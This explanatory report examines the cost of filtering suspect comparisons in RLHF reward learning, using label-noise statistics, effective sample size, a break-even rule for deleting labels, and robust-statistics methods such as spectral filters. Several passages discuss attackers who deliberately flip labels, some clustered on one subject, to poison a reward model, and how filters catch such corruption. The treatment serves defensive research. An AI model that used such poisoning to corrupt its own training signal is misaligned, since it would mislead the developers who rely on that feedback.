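# The Sample-Efficiency Cost of Filtering Suspect Feedback in Reward Learning

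## What counts as suspect feedback, and what can be done with it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. People say which of two responses to the same prompt is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to score any response. Developers then tune the language model to produce responses that score highly.

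Some of the comparisons are wrong because people click the wrong button, guess when two responses look equally good, or occasionally lie. The natural remedy is a filter, a rule that deletes suspect comparisons before training. But a filter strict enough to catch most of the bad labels will usually delete good ones too, which leaves the reward model with less to learn from. Sample efficiency is how much a model learns from a given number of examples, so this loss is called the sample-efficiency cost of filtering.

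### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label that names the better response. Most reward models connect scores to labels through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

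The reward gap is the model's score for the labelled winner minus its score for the labelled loser. The loss on one comparison is −log σ(reward gap). Training adjusts the model to minimise the average loss (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*). The loss is close to zero when the model scores the winner far above the loser, and it grows steadily as the model scores the loser further above the winner.

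If a reward model scores response A at 2 and response B at 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. If the label names A, the gap is +1 and the loss is 0.31. If the label has been flipped to B, the gap is −1 and the loss is 1.31. A label pushes on the scores with a force equal to the probability the model gave the opposite outcome, which is 0.27 for the unflipped label and 0.73 for the flipped one. The flipped label therefore pushes 2.7 times as hard, and if the scores were three points apart, it would push 20 times as hard. As the model improves, a flipped label does more damage but also becomes easier to spot, which is why many filters look for comparisons with a high loss.

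Most datasets still contain more correct labels than flipped ones, which helps the model rank responses correctly. If everyone would prefer A but 30% of the labels flip at random, the loss is smallest at a reward gap of about 0.85, where σ, the predicted probability of preferring A, equals 0.7. The model still ranks A first, but with less confidence. Shen and colleagues saw this effect when they deliberately flipped labels and the predicted probabilities clustered around 50%.

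Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Its loss has the same form as a reward model's, but it replaces the reward gap with the change in the labelled winner's log-probability since training began minus the same change for the labelled loser, multiplied by a constant. A flipped label therefore affects DPO much as it affects a reward model, so DPO experiments count as evidence about filtering. However, they tend to measure a later stage. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained with DPO and then counted how often the new model's responses beat those of the model they started from. This win rate need not rise and fall with a reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs.

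### Four sources of suspect labels

Calling a label flipped assumes that one response really is better than the other. The margin is the true difference in quality between them.

Random slips, as when an annotator is tired or misreads the screen, are equally likely at any margin. Asking the same judge twice comes closest to measuring them directly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days and chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two older OpenAI models used as judges changed their verdict about 14% of the time when run again on identical pairs. On the median question the rate was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but on the worst questions it was 46% and 56%, a less even spread than pure slips would produce.

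Other errors become more likely as the margin shrinks. Gao and colleagues simulate them by making each label correct with probability σ(margin/γ), where a larger γ means a less accurate annotator. With γ at 1, the label is wrong about 5% of the time at a margin of 3 and about 38% of the time at a margin of 0.5. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses a similar method to simulate what it considers the more realistic kind of noise. The people who judged twice fit this pattern, choosing the same side again in 74% of the cases they had first called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better". With so few repeats, that difference could be due to chance.

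Calling these errors is somewhat odd, because with γ = 1 the formula is the Bradley-Terry formula. The training data for a reward model fit with the logistic loss should include both outcomes for close pairs, because the split between them determines the size of the reward gap.

An attacker flips labels deliberately to teach the model something false, and can choose comparisons that look ordinary. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a filter that drops labels inconsistent with those on similar responses. They concede that it may fail when bad labels follow patterns similar to those of clean labels.

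Another source of suspect feedback is honest disagreement, where two careful people want different things and no single label is right. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) took 2,885 comparisons on which two experts agreed with each other and two crowd workers agreed with each other, and found that the experts and the crowd workers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. Carelessness is a poor explanation for these conflicts because two people agreed on each label.

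Some labels are hard to place in these groups. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research to argue that people often answer without having an opinion, because the form requires an answer. Such a label resembles a random error, except that the person had no real preference to misreport.

Different kinds of suspect feedback look the same in a typical dataset. Each record contains a prompt, two responses and a winner, so the only sign of a problem is a label that differs from what a reward model or a second annotator would have chosen. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides labelling error into the ambiguity of the item, stable differences between people, and one person's lapses. Separating these requires several people per item and repeat judgements by the same person, and few datasets have either. Jha set out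 to compare groups of annotators on four datasets but had to drop two, because one never had two people rate the same item and the other had removed the annotators' identities.

Repeat judgements also don't reveal when an annotator consistently interprets the question differently from everyone else. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative". That person will pass every consistency check.

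### How many labels are wrong?

The usual estimate of the noise rate in feedback is 20% to 40%. Gao and colleagues' table of published rates lists 19% to 37% for human labels on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots. They describe this noise as errors by crowd workers.

The original numbers mean something slightly different. They appear to come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which used 58 labellers, most of them graduate students. Two labellers agreed 81% of the time without ties and 63% of the time with ties as a third option, so they disagreed 19% and 37% of the time. The range therefore measures disagreement between people, not error against a reference label, and the upper end includes cases where one person chose a winner and the other chose a tie.

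The difference matters for any calculation that uses the flip rate ε, the share of labels that are wrong. Suppose there is one right answer and each person misses it independently with probability ε. Two people disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2ε(1 − ε). A disagreement rate of 19% then implies a flip rate of about 11%. If people tend to make the same mistakes, the flip rate is higher than that, because two people who make the same error agree. Raw agreement also overstates how reliable the labellers are, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. *Rating Roulette* (2025) re-analysed the MT-Bench votes and found raw agreement of 82.7% but a Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, of 0.478.

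*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a newer estimate that does use reference labels. They come from a verified set in which annotators could search the web, have a language model run code and consult other AI tools before deciding. People working without AI tools matched those labels on 81% of objective comparisons and 76% of subjective ones, which implies error rates of 19% and 24%. These are probably the better figures to use, though on subjective comparisons the reference label is itself a careful opinion.

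The share of feedback that counts as suspect depends on how it is checked. HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons released by Anthropic, has been checked in at least three ways. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), annotators relabelled 100 random comparisons without seeing the original labels and disagreed with 13 of them. In *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model trained on the whole set scored the rejected response higher in 25% of cases. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that flags probable label errors, and it flagged 39%. Their method treats responses singly instead of in pairs, so their figure is only roughly comparable. Still, if the blind recheck is anywhere near right, most of what Cleanlab flagged was labelled correctly.

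High published agreement can also mislead, because the dataset may already have been filtered before release. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected up to five ratings per response and kept the three that agreed best. After this selection and several rounds of review, agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### What to do with a suspect label

There are six options.

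- Keep it: train on everything and rely on the honest majority. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models that Shen and colleagues trained retained 79% to 95% of their accuracy.
- Delete it: drop every comparison that fails some test, or trim, which means deleting a fixed number of items that rank highest on some measure of risk.
- Flip it: swap winner and loser. Doing this to the 25% of HH-RLHF labels mentioned above raised the score of a DPO-trained model from 51.0 to 55.7 in *RLTHF*.
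- Down-weight it: leave the comparison in, but let it count for less in training.
- Correct the loss: change the formula so that random flips cancel out on average. The version for DPO in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is [(1 − ε) × loss as labelled − ε × loss with the label swapped] / (1 − 2ε).
- Relabel it: ask again. Liu and colleagues put their cost at 10 to 70 cents per comparison.

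The right choice depends on where the label came from, which the dataset does not record. Loss correction requires random flips at a known rate, and it fails at a rate of 50%, where its denominator is zero. Flipping a label corrects it if the annotator made a slip, but misrepresents the annotator if the label was an honest minority opinion. Deletion shrinks the dataset and can also change what it represents. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of the prompts.

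### The two errors of a filter

A filter can wrongly delete an honest label or keep a flipped one. Brodley and Friedl (2011, first published in 1999) distinguished these errors for ordinary classification in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, and the distinction carries over directly to reward learning. They trained several classifiers on part of the data and used each one to check the labels in the rest. A majority filter deletes a label when more than half of the classifiers disagree with it, while a consensus filter deletes it only when all of them disagree.

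To see the downside of strictness, suppose 200 of 1,000 comparisons are flipped, and three classifiers each wrongly flag 20% of honest labels and miss 20% of flipped ones. If their mistakes are independent, the two filters perform as follows.

| Filter | Honest labels deleted, of 800 | Flipped labels kept, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 6 | 98 |
| Majority | 83 | 21 |

Moving from consensus to majority removes 77 more flipped labels and 77 more honest ones. When the same classifiers filter cleaner data, with only 50 flipped labels in the 1,000, the move removes 19 more flipped labels and 91 more honest ones, or nearly five honest labels for each flipped one. The ratio is worse because there are fewer flipped labels to find.

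Real classifiers do worse than this because they misjudge the same items. Brodley and Friedl warn that an exception to a general rule looks just like a mistake. An unusual but correct preference is such an exception. They advise using the consensus filter when data are scarce and the majority filter when data are plentiful.

That is sensible, but it doesn't specify how many honest labels are worth losing to remove one bad one. Losing one honest label for each bad one removed may be worthwhile if the bad label is part of a planned attack, and wasteful if it is a random slip that four honest labels would have outvoted anyway.

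## When does deleting labels leave more usable signal than keeping them?

If labels flip at random, a filter can remove almost three honest labels for every flipped one without reducing the usable signal in nearly clean data, but only about one when nearly half the labels are flipped. These limits come from calculating the set's effective sample size, which is the number of clean labels that would carry as much information as the noisy set.

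### What a noisy label is worth

For this calculation, an honest label is whatever a careful annotator would choose, and a flipped label is the reverse of that choice. When the margin is small, a careful annotator will often choose the worse response, so many honest labels are wrong too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry formula with no reversals added, so all of them count as honest here, but 33.6% differed from the noiseless label. Reward followed the same scaling trend as with noiseless labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

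Suppose the margin is 0.2, so an honest annotator picks the better response 55% of the time. Each label counts as +1 if it is for the better response and −1 if it is for the worse one. Honest labels then average +0.1 and flipped labels average −0.1, so H honest and F flipped labels add up to about 0.1 × (H − F).

Chance scatters the total around that value. Each label adds almost the same amount of scatter whether it is honest or flipped, because at a small margin both are close to coin tosses. The standard deviation of the total is about √(H + F). How reliably the total points to the better response depends on the signal divided by the scatter, 0.1 × (H − F) / √(H + F). For m clean labels the same ratio is 0.1 × √m. Setting the two equal gives

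effective sample size = (H − F)² / (H + F)

An unfiltered set of n labels with flip rate ε carries as much information as n(1 − 2ε)² clean labels. If 200 of 1,000 labels are flipped, the signal is 60 and the scatter about 32, a ratio of 1.9. A set of 360 clean labels gives the same ratio. Each flipped label cancels a correct one, so the signal falls by 40%. Information is proportional to the square of the signal, so it falls by 64%.

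Random label flips weaken the signal but don't change its direction. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) proves this for a simple classifier that compares the averages of two groups. Flipping each label with probability ε multiplies the learned signal by 1 − 2ε, and every decision stays the same if there is enough data.

For reward models, the best evidence comes from research on privacy, where the flips are random because a machine makes them. In *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023) studied reversing each annotator's answer with a known probability ε to hide what each person chose. They proved that this increases the error of a linear reward model by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), and that no method offering the same privacy can do better by more than a constant factor, provided the features and weights are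 bounded. Error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so making up for the flips takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. In the strictest setting they simulated, 47.5% of labels are reversed and this factor is 400.

DPO follows the same law, at least in theory. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) found that DPO with a loss correction needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times the samples that ordinary DPO needs on clean data. They assume a known flip rate ε, a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, and training responses that cover those features well. The factor is a ratio of two guarantees, so a given training run could need fewer extra samples.

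Careless reading by annotators weakens the link between quality and label, as flips do. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) models this carelessness and finds that the information in a label is again proportional to the square of that link's strength. If honest labels are right 55% of the time, Xing's lower bound implies that choosing the better of two responses with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 81 labels. Flipping 20% of them reduces the signal to 60% of its strength and raises the minimum to about 225.

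Particle physicists have used the formula for years. To study how matter and antimatter differ, they must tag each B meson as one or the other from the particles around it. Some mesons go untagged, and others are tagged wrongly. In *B-flavor tagging at Belle II*, Abudinén, Akopov and colleagues (2021) call 1 − 2w the dilution factor, where w is the share of tags that are wrong. Multiplying its square by the share of mesons tagged gives the effective tagging efficiency, which they measured at 30%. At that efficiency, 100,000 mesons are statistically equivalent to 30,000 perfectly tagged ones. Leaving a meson untagged corresponds to deleting a label, and physicists judge a tagging method by its effective efficiency, not by its error rate alone.

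### Two filters and 100,000 comparisons

The table applies the formula to a fairly good filter, which deletes 75% of flipped labels and 15% of honest ones, and to a weak filter, which deletes 30% of flipped labels and 25% of honest ones.

| Flip rate before | Filter | Honest labels kept | Flipped labels kept | Flip rate after | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 80,000 | 20,000 | 20% | 36,000 |
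| 20% | good | 68,000 | 5,000 | 6.8% | 54,400 |
| 20% | weak | 60,000 | 14,000 | 18.9% | 28,600 |
| 5% | none | 95,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 81,000 |
| 5% | good | 80,750 | 1,250 | 1.5% | 77,100 |

At a flip rate of 20%, the good filter raises the effective sample size by half. At 5%, it distinguishes flipped from unflipped labels just as well but lowers the effective sample size, because it deletes 14,250 unflipped labels to remove 3,750 flipped ones. The filter breaks even at a flip rate of about 7%.

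The weak filter lowers the noise rate from 20% to 19% but destroys a fifth of the information, so a lower noise rate does not prove that a filter helped. Beating a random subset of the same size does not prove it either. Deleting 26,000 labels at random would leave an effective sample size of 26,600, so the weak filter does better than random deletion but worse than no filtering. A model trained on the filtered labels should instead be compared with one trained on all the labels.

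### The break-even rule

Suppose a developer is considering whether to delete a small batch of labels, of which a share q is flipped. Each label in the batch carries a net signal of 1 − 2q on average, and each label in the whole dataset carries 1 − 2ε. Deleting 1% of the labels removes 1% of the squared scatter, which raises the effective sample size by 1%. It also removes some signal, and because the formula squares the signal, that loss counts double. Deletion pays when the batch's net signal per label is less than half the dataset's average:

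1 − 2q < (1 − 2ε)/2, or q > (1 + 2ε)/4

When 20% of all labels are flipped, deleting a small batch helps if more than 35% of its labels are flipped. Deleting 1,000 of the 100,000 labels raises the effective sample size from 36,000 to about 36,120 if 40% of the deleted labels are flipped, and lowers it to about 35,880 if 30% are. Deletion can therefore help even when most of the batch is not flipped, because the batch's net signal, though still correct, is too weak to make up for the noise it adds.

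| Flip rate ε | Effective size of 100,000 labels | Delete a batch if more than this share is flipped | Honest labels worth losing per flipped one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96,000 | 25.5% | 2.9 |
| 5% | 81,000 | 27.5% | 2.6 |
| 10% | 64,000 | 30% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 36,000 | 35% | 1.9 |
| 30% | 16,000 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 45% | 1.2 |

The threshold rises with the flip rate, but much more slowly. In a dataset with 5% flips, a batch is worth deleting only if its flip rate is at least 5.5 times the average. At 20% flips, the batch's rate must be 1.75 times the average, and at 40% it need be only slightly above average. This is why a mediocre filter can help on very noisy data but hurt on fairly clean data.

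Here, ε is the flip rate of the labels still in the set. If a developer deletes the most suspect labels first, the threshold falls from 35% when 20% of the remaining labels are flipped to 27.5% when 5% are. The threshold for deleting a large batch at once is about one percentage point lower for the filters above.

The rule can be used to choose between Brodley and Friedl's consensus and majority filters in the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons. With 200 flips, half of the labels that only the majority filter deletes are flipped, which is well above the threshold. The effective sample size is 360 without a filter, 543 with the consensus filter and 656 with the majority filter. With 50 flips, only 17% of those labels are flipped, and the consensus filter does better. The effective sample size is then 810 without a filter, 872 with the consensus filter and 836 with the majority filter.

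The formula does not support Brodley and Friedl's advice to filter more strictly when data are plentiful, because doubling the dataset doubles the effective sample size under every filter and so leaves the best filter unchanged. Their advice makes more sense for errors that share a direction. Random flips average out as data accumulate, but a shared error remains, so with plenty of data, removing it is worth losing many honest labels.

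*Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) includes a related result from voting theory, that adding members who are less accurate than the existing average can make a majority vote more accurate. The new members must still be right more than half the time on average. When only a few members are added and the question is difficult, the break-even rule sets a higher threshold. If the existing members are right 60% of the time, the new members must be right more than 55% of the time.

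Applying the rule requires the dataset's flip rate and the flipped share of the batch. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) estimates the flip rate by fitting a reward on some comparisons and measuring how often it disagrees with the labels on others. Using the same comparisons for both gives too low an estimate, presumably because the reward has already fit some of the flipped labels. The method also requires a true flip rate below 50%, because a dataset with 70% of its labels flipped is indistinguishable from one with 30% flipped and everyone's preferences reversed. An error of ten percentage points in ε moves the threshold by only five.

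The share of flipped labels in the batch is harder to estimate and usually requires checking a sample by hand. Even a rough check can be enough, because the threshold for deletion always lies between 25% and 50%. Developers should keep a batch if less than 25% of its labels are flipped. If more than 50% are flipped, they should delete the batch or, better, reverse its labels. Physicists routinely make this reversal, according to *Novel method for the identification of the production flavor of neutral charmed mesons* (2023), which is why their share of wrong tags never exceeds 50%.

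HH-RLHF shows how hard the rule can be to satisfy. If 13% of its labels are flipped, as the blind recheck suggested, every 100,000 labels carry as much signal as 54,800 clean ones. Deleting the 39% that Cleanlab flagged would leave 61,000 clean labels if Cleanlab had caught every flip, but would lose signal overall if it had missed more than about an eighth of them. Both percentages are rough, but a filter that flags three times as many labels as are wrong has to catch a large majority of the wrong ones for deletion to help.

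### What happens when the assumptions fail

The formula and the rule hold when margins are small, every label counts equally in training, and neither the flips nor the deletions depend on what the comparison is about. None of these assumptions holds exactly for real data.

Large margins strengthen the case for filtering, and they can reverse the verdict. When honest annotators nearly always agree, flips are the main source of error instead of a small addition to a lot of existing scatter. A theorem in Grofman and colleagues gives the exchange rate between numbers and accuracy for a majority vote on a question with a right answer. If N voters are each right with probability p, then a group whose members are right with probability p − x does equally well when it has y more members, where

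y = N × x(2p − 1 − x) / [4p(1 − p)(p − x − ½)²]

Suppose honest annotators name the better response 95% of the time. Flipping 5% of labels at random lowers that to 90.5%. By the theorem, the number of labels needed then rises by a factor of 2.2, compared with 1.2 under the small-margin formula. So 100,000 of these labels are equivalent to about 44,800 clean ones, rather than the 81,000 implied by the small-margin formula. After the good filter, the remaining 82,000 labels are equivalent to about 61,400 clean ones. At this flip rate, the filter gains a good deal of information on clear-cut comparisons but loses some on close ones. It breaks even when honest annotators name the better response about 77% of the time.

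The 5% row of the first table is therefore less general than it looks. A filter can be justified on a dataset of obvious comparisons, such as a helpful answer against gibberish, even if it would discard too much usable signal on pairs of competent answers.

Keeping the labels becomes more attractive if flips are more common on close comparisons. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) analyses this case for preference optimization, the family of methods that includes DPO. The correctly labelled examples then lie further from the boundary between the two answers, and the guarantee for uniform flips still holds if the highest flip rate replaces the average one. These flips therefore do no more harm than uniform flips at the highest rate, and possibly much less.

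Flips that cluster on one subject have the opposite effect. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 labels are flipped, all within the 8,000 comparisons about medical advice. The formula still gives 81,000, but 62.5% of the medical labels are now flipped, so the reward model will learn to score the worse medical answers higher. More data of the same kind would only strengthen this error. Labelers could produce such a cluster by accident if they misread the instructions in the same way, and an attacker would try to produce one. Filtering then helps far more than the rule implies, provided the filter can find the cluster.

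Deletions that depend on content usually remove more usable signal than the formula accounts for. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) builds on a result that the number of samples needed depends on the margins and on how well the comparisons connect the responses to each other. For example, a filter might delete most comparisons between short and long answers because annotators often disagree about length. The reward model could still rank answers within each group, but it would have little basis for ranking short answers against long ones, and counting the remaining labels would not reveal this gap.

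A filter loses less than the formula suggests when it mostly deletes honest labels from people who barely read the responses. As Xing points out, learning is limited by the total information in the labels, not their number, and these labels carry almost none. However, a near-even split may also mean that one response is much better in a way that is hard to notice, and a developer would want to relabel those comparisons rather than lose them.

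If training can weight each batch by its reliability instead of weighting all labels equally, more labels are worth keeping. The threshold for deletion rises to 50%, because a label with a small weight adds very little scatter.

The effective sample size measures how accurately the model learns which response is better, but not how accurately it learns the size of the difference. At small margins, a 20% flip rate shrinks the learned reward gaps to 60% of their true size, however many labels there are. The good filter restores them to 86%, and the weak one to only 62%. Uniform shrinkage doesn't change any ranking, and a developer who knows the flip rate can undo it by rescaling. But it matters to anyone who uses the scores as probabilities or weighs them against another term in training.

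Cleaning can distort the scale in the other direction. In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026) studied ordinary classification, not preferences, and compared training on every label from m annotators with training on one majority-vote label per item. Majority voting discards all the dissenting labels and inflates the model's scores by a factor of roughly √m, which makes the model overconfident. It also wastes information when the model correctly describes how people label, because the variance of the learned direction then falls in proportion to 1/m with all the labels but only 1/√m with majority votes. With nine annotators, ignoring constants, these factors are 1/9 and 1/3.

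When the model of the labelling process is wrong, the ranking reverses and majority voting does better than training on all the labels. Adding annotators then stops reducing the variance when training uses all the labels, while majority voting keeps improving at its slower rate. In experiments on two real datasets and one partly synthetic one, training on all the labels gave lower classification error and better-calibrated predictions.

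## What does robust statistics say protection costs?

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are wrong. A good robust method needs a few percent more observations than an ordinary one to be equally accurate on clean data. If some of the data are corrupted, even a robust method leaves an error that depends on the corrupted share and does not shrink as the dataset grows. As a result, corruption usually overtakes the shortage of honest labels as the larger source of error as the dataset gets bigger.

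The effective sample size assumes that labels are flipped at random. Robust statistics also allows for errors that push in the same direction, such as an attacker's labels or a misreading shared by many annotators.

### The price in extra data

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a simple model of dirty data. A share 1 − ε of the observations comes from an honest source, and the rest comes from a source that could be anything:

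observed data = (1 − ε) × honest data + ε × arbitrary data

This is Huber's contamination model. It covers both random flips and annotators who always pick the longer answer. From here on, ε means the share of corrupted items of any kind, with the flip rate as a special case.

An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted data that can push it arbitrarily far from the truth. Its efficiency is the variance of the best possible estimate divided by its own variance, both on clean data. An estimate with 50% efficiency needs twice as many observations to match the best one. The standard formulas give these figures for estimating the centre of a large sample of clean, normally distributed data.

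| Estimate | Breakdown point | Efficiency | Extra data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0% | 100% | none |
| Trimmed mean, 5% off each end | 5% | 97% | 3% |
| Trimmed mean, 10% off each end | 10% | 94% | 6% |
| Trimmed mean, 25% off each end | 25% | 84% | 20% |
| Huber estimator | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| Median | 50% | 64% | 57% |

The Huber estimator treats values near the centre as the mean does, but beyond a cutoff (here 1.345 standard deviations) a value's influence on the estimate stops growing. It has the same breakdown point as the median and needs only about a tenth as much extra data. But the breakdown point is a crude measure, because an estimate can be badly wrong long before it breaks down completely.

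Trimming reduces sample efficiency less than the amount of deleted data would suggest. Taking 10% off each end removes a fifth of the data, and losing a random fifth would require 25% more data to compensate. The trimmed mean needs only 6% more, because the deleted values still determine which values are in the middle.

Label filters rarely get this advantage, because a filter that deletes labels to which a reward model assigns low probability cuts only one end of the distribution. Cutting only the top 10% of clean, normally distributed data lowers the average by 0.2 standard deviations, regardless of sample size.

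Huber chose his cutoff to minimise the worst-case variance when the bad data are symmetric around the centre, according to *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024). The best cutoff depends on the contamination rate, ε. For 1% contamination it is 1.95 standard deviations, which requires 1% more data if the sample turns out to be clean. The extra data needed rises to 5% with the cutoff for 5% contamination, and to 14% with the cutoff for 20%.

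This tradeoff can be worthwhile. Suppose 10% of the values come from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation of the rest. The mean and the median then have almost the same variance, and the mean needs 39% more data to match the precision of the Huber estimator with the cutoff in the table.

A reward model's usual loss already provides some of this protection, because the gradient from any one label with respect to the scores is at most 1 in size. A label also has only two possible values, so it cannot be an outlier by itself. The danger comes from many labels that shift the scores in the same direction.

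### The error that more data cannot remove

Suppose 52% of honest annotators prefer response A to response B, and 5% of all answers come from people who always choose B. Response A gets 0.95 × 52% = 49.4% of the votes and loses. More votes from the same mixture only bring A's share closer to 49.4%.

Knowing that 5% of the answers are corrupt does not solve the problem. If 46.7% of honest annotators preferred A and the corrupt 5% always chose A, A's share would also be 49.4%. The two situations produce identical data, but their correct answers are opposite.

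The share of corrupted answers that a majority vote on one comparison can tolerate therefore depends on how close the comparison is. If a share p of honest annotators prefer A, people who always choose B reverse the result once they supply more than 1 − 1/(2p) of the answers. This threshold is 47% when honest annotators favour A by 95% to 5%, 17% when they favour it by 60% to 40%, and 4% at 52% to 48%.

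The same argument works for averages. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, consider two normal populations whose averages differ by a small multiple of ε. An adversary can add different bad data to each so that the two mixtures are identical. Every estimator must then have an error of order ε for at least one of the populations, even with infinite data.

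With one normal variable and 5% contamination, this unavoidable error is 0.066 standard deviations, which is also the median's largest possible bias. The median's sampling error falls below that level after about 360 observations.

The unavoidable error grows when honest data can include more extreme values, because an attacker's data are then harder to distinguish from honest data. Ignoring constants, Diakonikolas and Kane give a minimum error of ε for normal data, ε√log(1/ε) for data known only to have tails as thin as a normal distribution's, and √ε for data known only to have bounded variance. At 5% contamination (ε = 0.05), these are 0.05, 0.09 and 0.22.

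### How much data makes corruption the main problem

A linear reward model gives each response a score that is a weighted sum of d features, and training has to estimate all d weights. For the related problem of estimating a d-dimensional average, Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, proved that the best achievable squared error is of order d/n or ε², whichever is larger. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) gives the same result as a sum:

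error ≈ √(d/n) + ε

The first term is the sampling error, which shrinks as n grows. The second is the bias from corruption, which does not. They are equal when √(d/n) = ε, or

n = d/ε²

The table shows this crossover for a few cases. The last column uses 4,096 features, a common width for the final layer of a mid-sized language model.

| Corrupted share | 10 features | 100 features | 4,096 features |
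|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 million | 41 million |
| 5% | 4,000 | 40,000 | 1.6 million |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 410,000 |
| 20% | 250 | 2,500 | 102,000 |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates because the theorems leave out constants. The right value of d is also unclear for a reward model with billions of trainable parameters. Many features overlap, so the relevant d is probably smaller than the width of the layer.

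Still, the crossover gives a rough way to judge a strict filter. Suppose a filter deletes half the dataset and lowers the corrupted share from 5% to 1%. With 100 features, the estimated error changes as follows.

| Comparisons before filtering | Error without the filter | Error with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

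The filter breaks even at about 107 comparisons per feature, which is roughly 11,000 comparisons with 100 features or 440,000 with 4,096. If the errors share a direction, Brodley and Friedl's advice to filter more strictly when data are plentiful begins to apply at roughly this point.

All of this assumes that the corrupted share stays the same as the dataset grows. That is reasonable if 5% of all annotators misread the instructions. But an attacker with a few accounts may control a fixed number of labels, whose share shrinks as honest labels are added. Chen and colleagues' result implies that up to about √(nd) corrupted items leave the error at the same order as on clean data. That is about 3,200 items for a dataset with n = 100,000 items and d = 100 features. Collecting more honest labels therefore protects against such an attack, and a filter that discards honest labels loses some of that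 protection.

The error also depends on the choice of robust method. Taking the median of each feature separately can produce a bias of order ε√d, because small errors in many features add up. With 100 features and 5% corruption, that is 0.5 instead of 0.05. In the same example of 100,000 items, this method keeps the clean error rate only if no more than about 300 items are corrupted. Tukey's median, which uses every direction in the data, achieves the best possible rate, but computing it is infeasible when there are many features.

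### How a spectral filter finds coordinated bad data

In 2016, two groups published the first efficient algorithms for this problem whose tolerance for corruption did not fall sharply as the number of features grew. The approach of one group, Ilias Diakonikolas and five co-authors, led to the spectral filter.

Bad points can be hard to detect because individually they need not look unusual. In normally distributed data with 10,000 features, each with variance 1, almost every uncorrupted point lies about 100 units from the true average. An attacker can place 1% of the points at the same distance, all in one direction. No check on distance will catch them, yet they move the average by 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit, which is one standard deviation of a single feature.

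Together, however, the bad points leave a trace. They raise the variance in their shared direction from 1 to about 100. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) sets out a filter that looks for this excess:

1. Compute the average of the points and their covariance matrix, which gives the variance in every direction.
2. Find the direction with the largest variance.
3. If that variance is close to what honest data would produce, stop and report the average.
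4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the average along that direction.
5. Delete the points in the part of the tail that contains many more points than honest data would, and return to step 1.

In the example, most honest points fall within three units of the true average along the suspicious direction, while the bad points lie 100 units away, so one pass removes them.

The filter can safely miss bad points that do little harm. If the attacker moves the same 1% of points only 2 units in one direction, the variance rises by just 0.04, so the filter probably misses them, but the average moves by only 0.02. The filter also misses bad points scattered in random directions, but their effects mostly cancel. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that a filter needs to find only the outliers that can change the estimate. By that standard, the share of flipped labels a filter catches is a poor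 measure of how much it protects the estimate.

They prove that, under certain conditions, fewer than a third of the points deleted in each pass are honest, so the filter loses fewer than one honest point for every two bad ones it removes. On a dataset of 100,000 points with 5% corruption, it would delete fewer than 2,500 honest points in total. At this corruption rate, the break-even rule for random flips allows a loss of 2.6 honest labels per flipped one, so the filter would easily meet it.

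The guarantee holds only if the honest data are stable, meaning that removing any small share of the honest points leaves the average and variance of the rest close to their true values in every direction. The honest data must also have thin tails, their covariance must be roughly known, and the corrupted share must be small.

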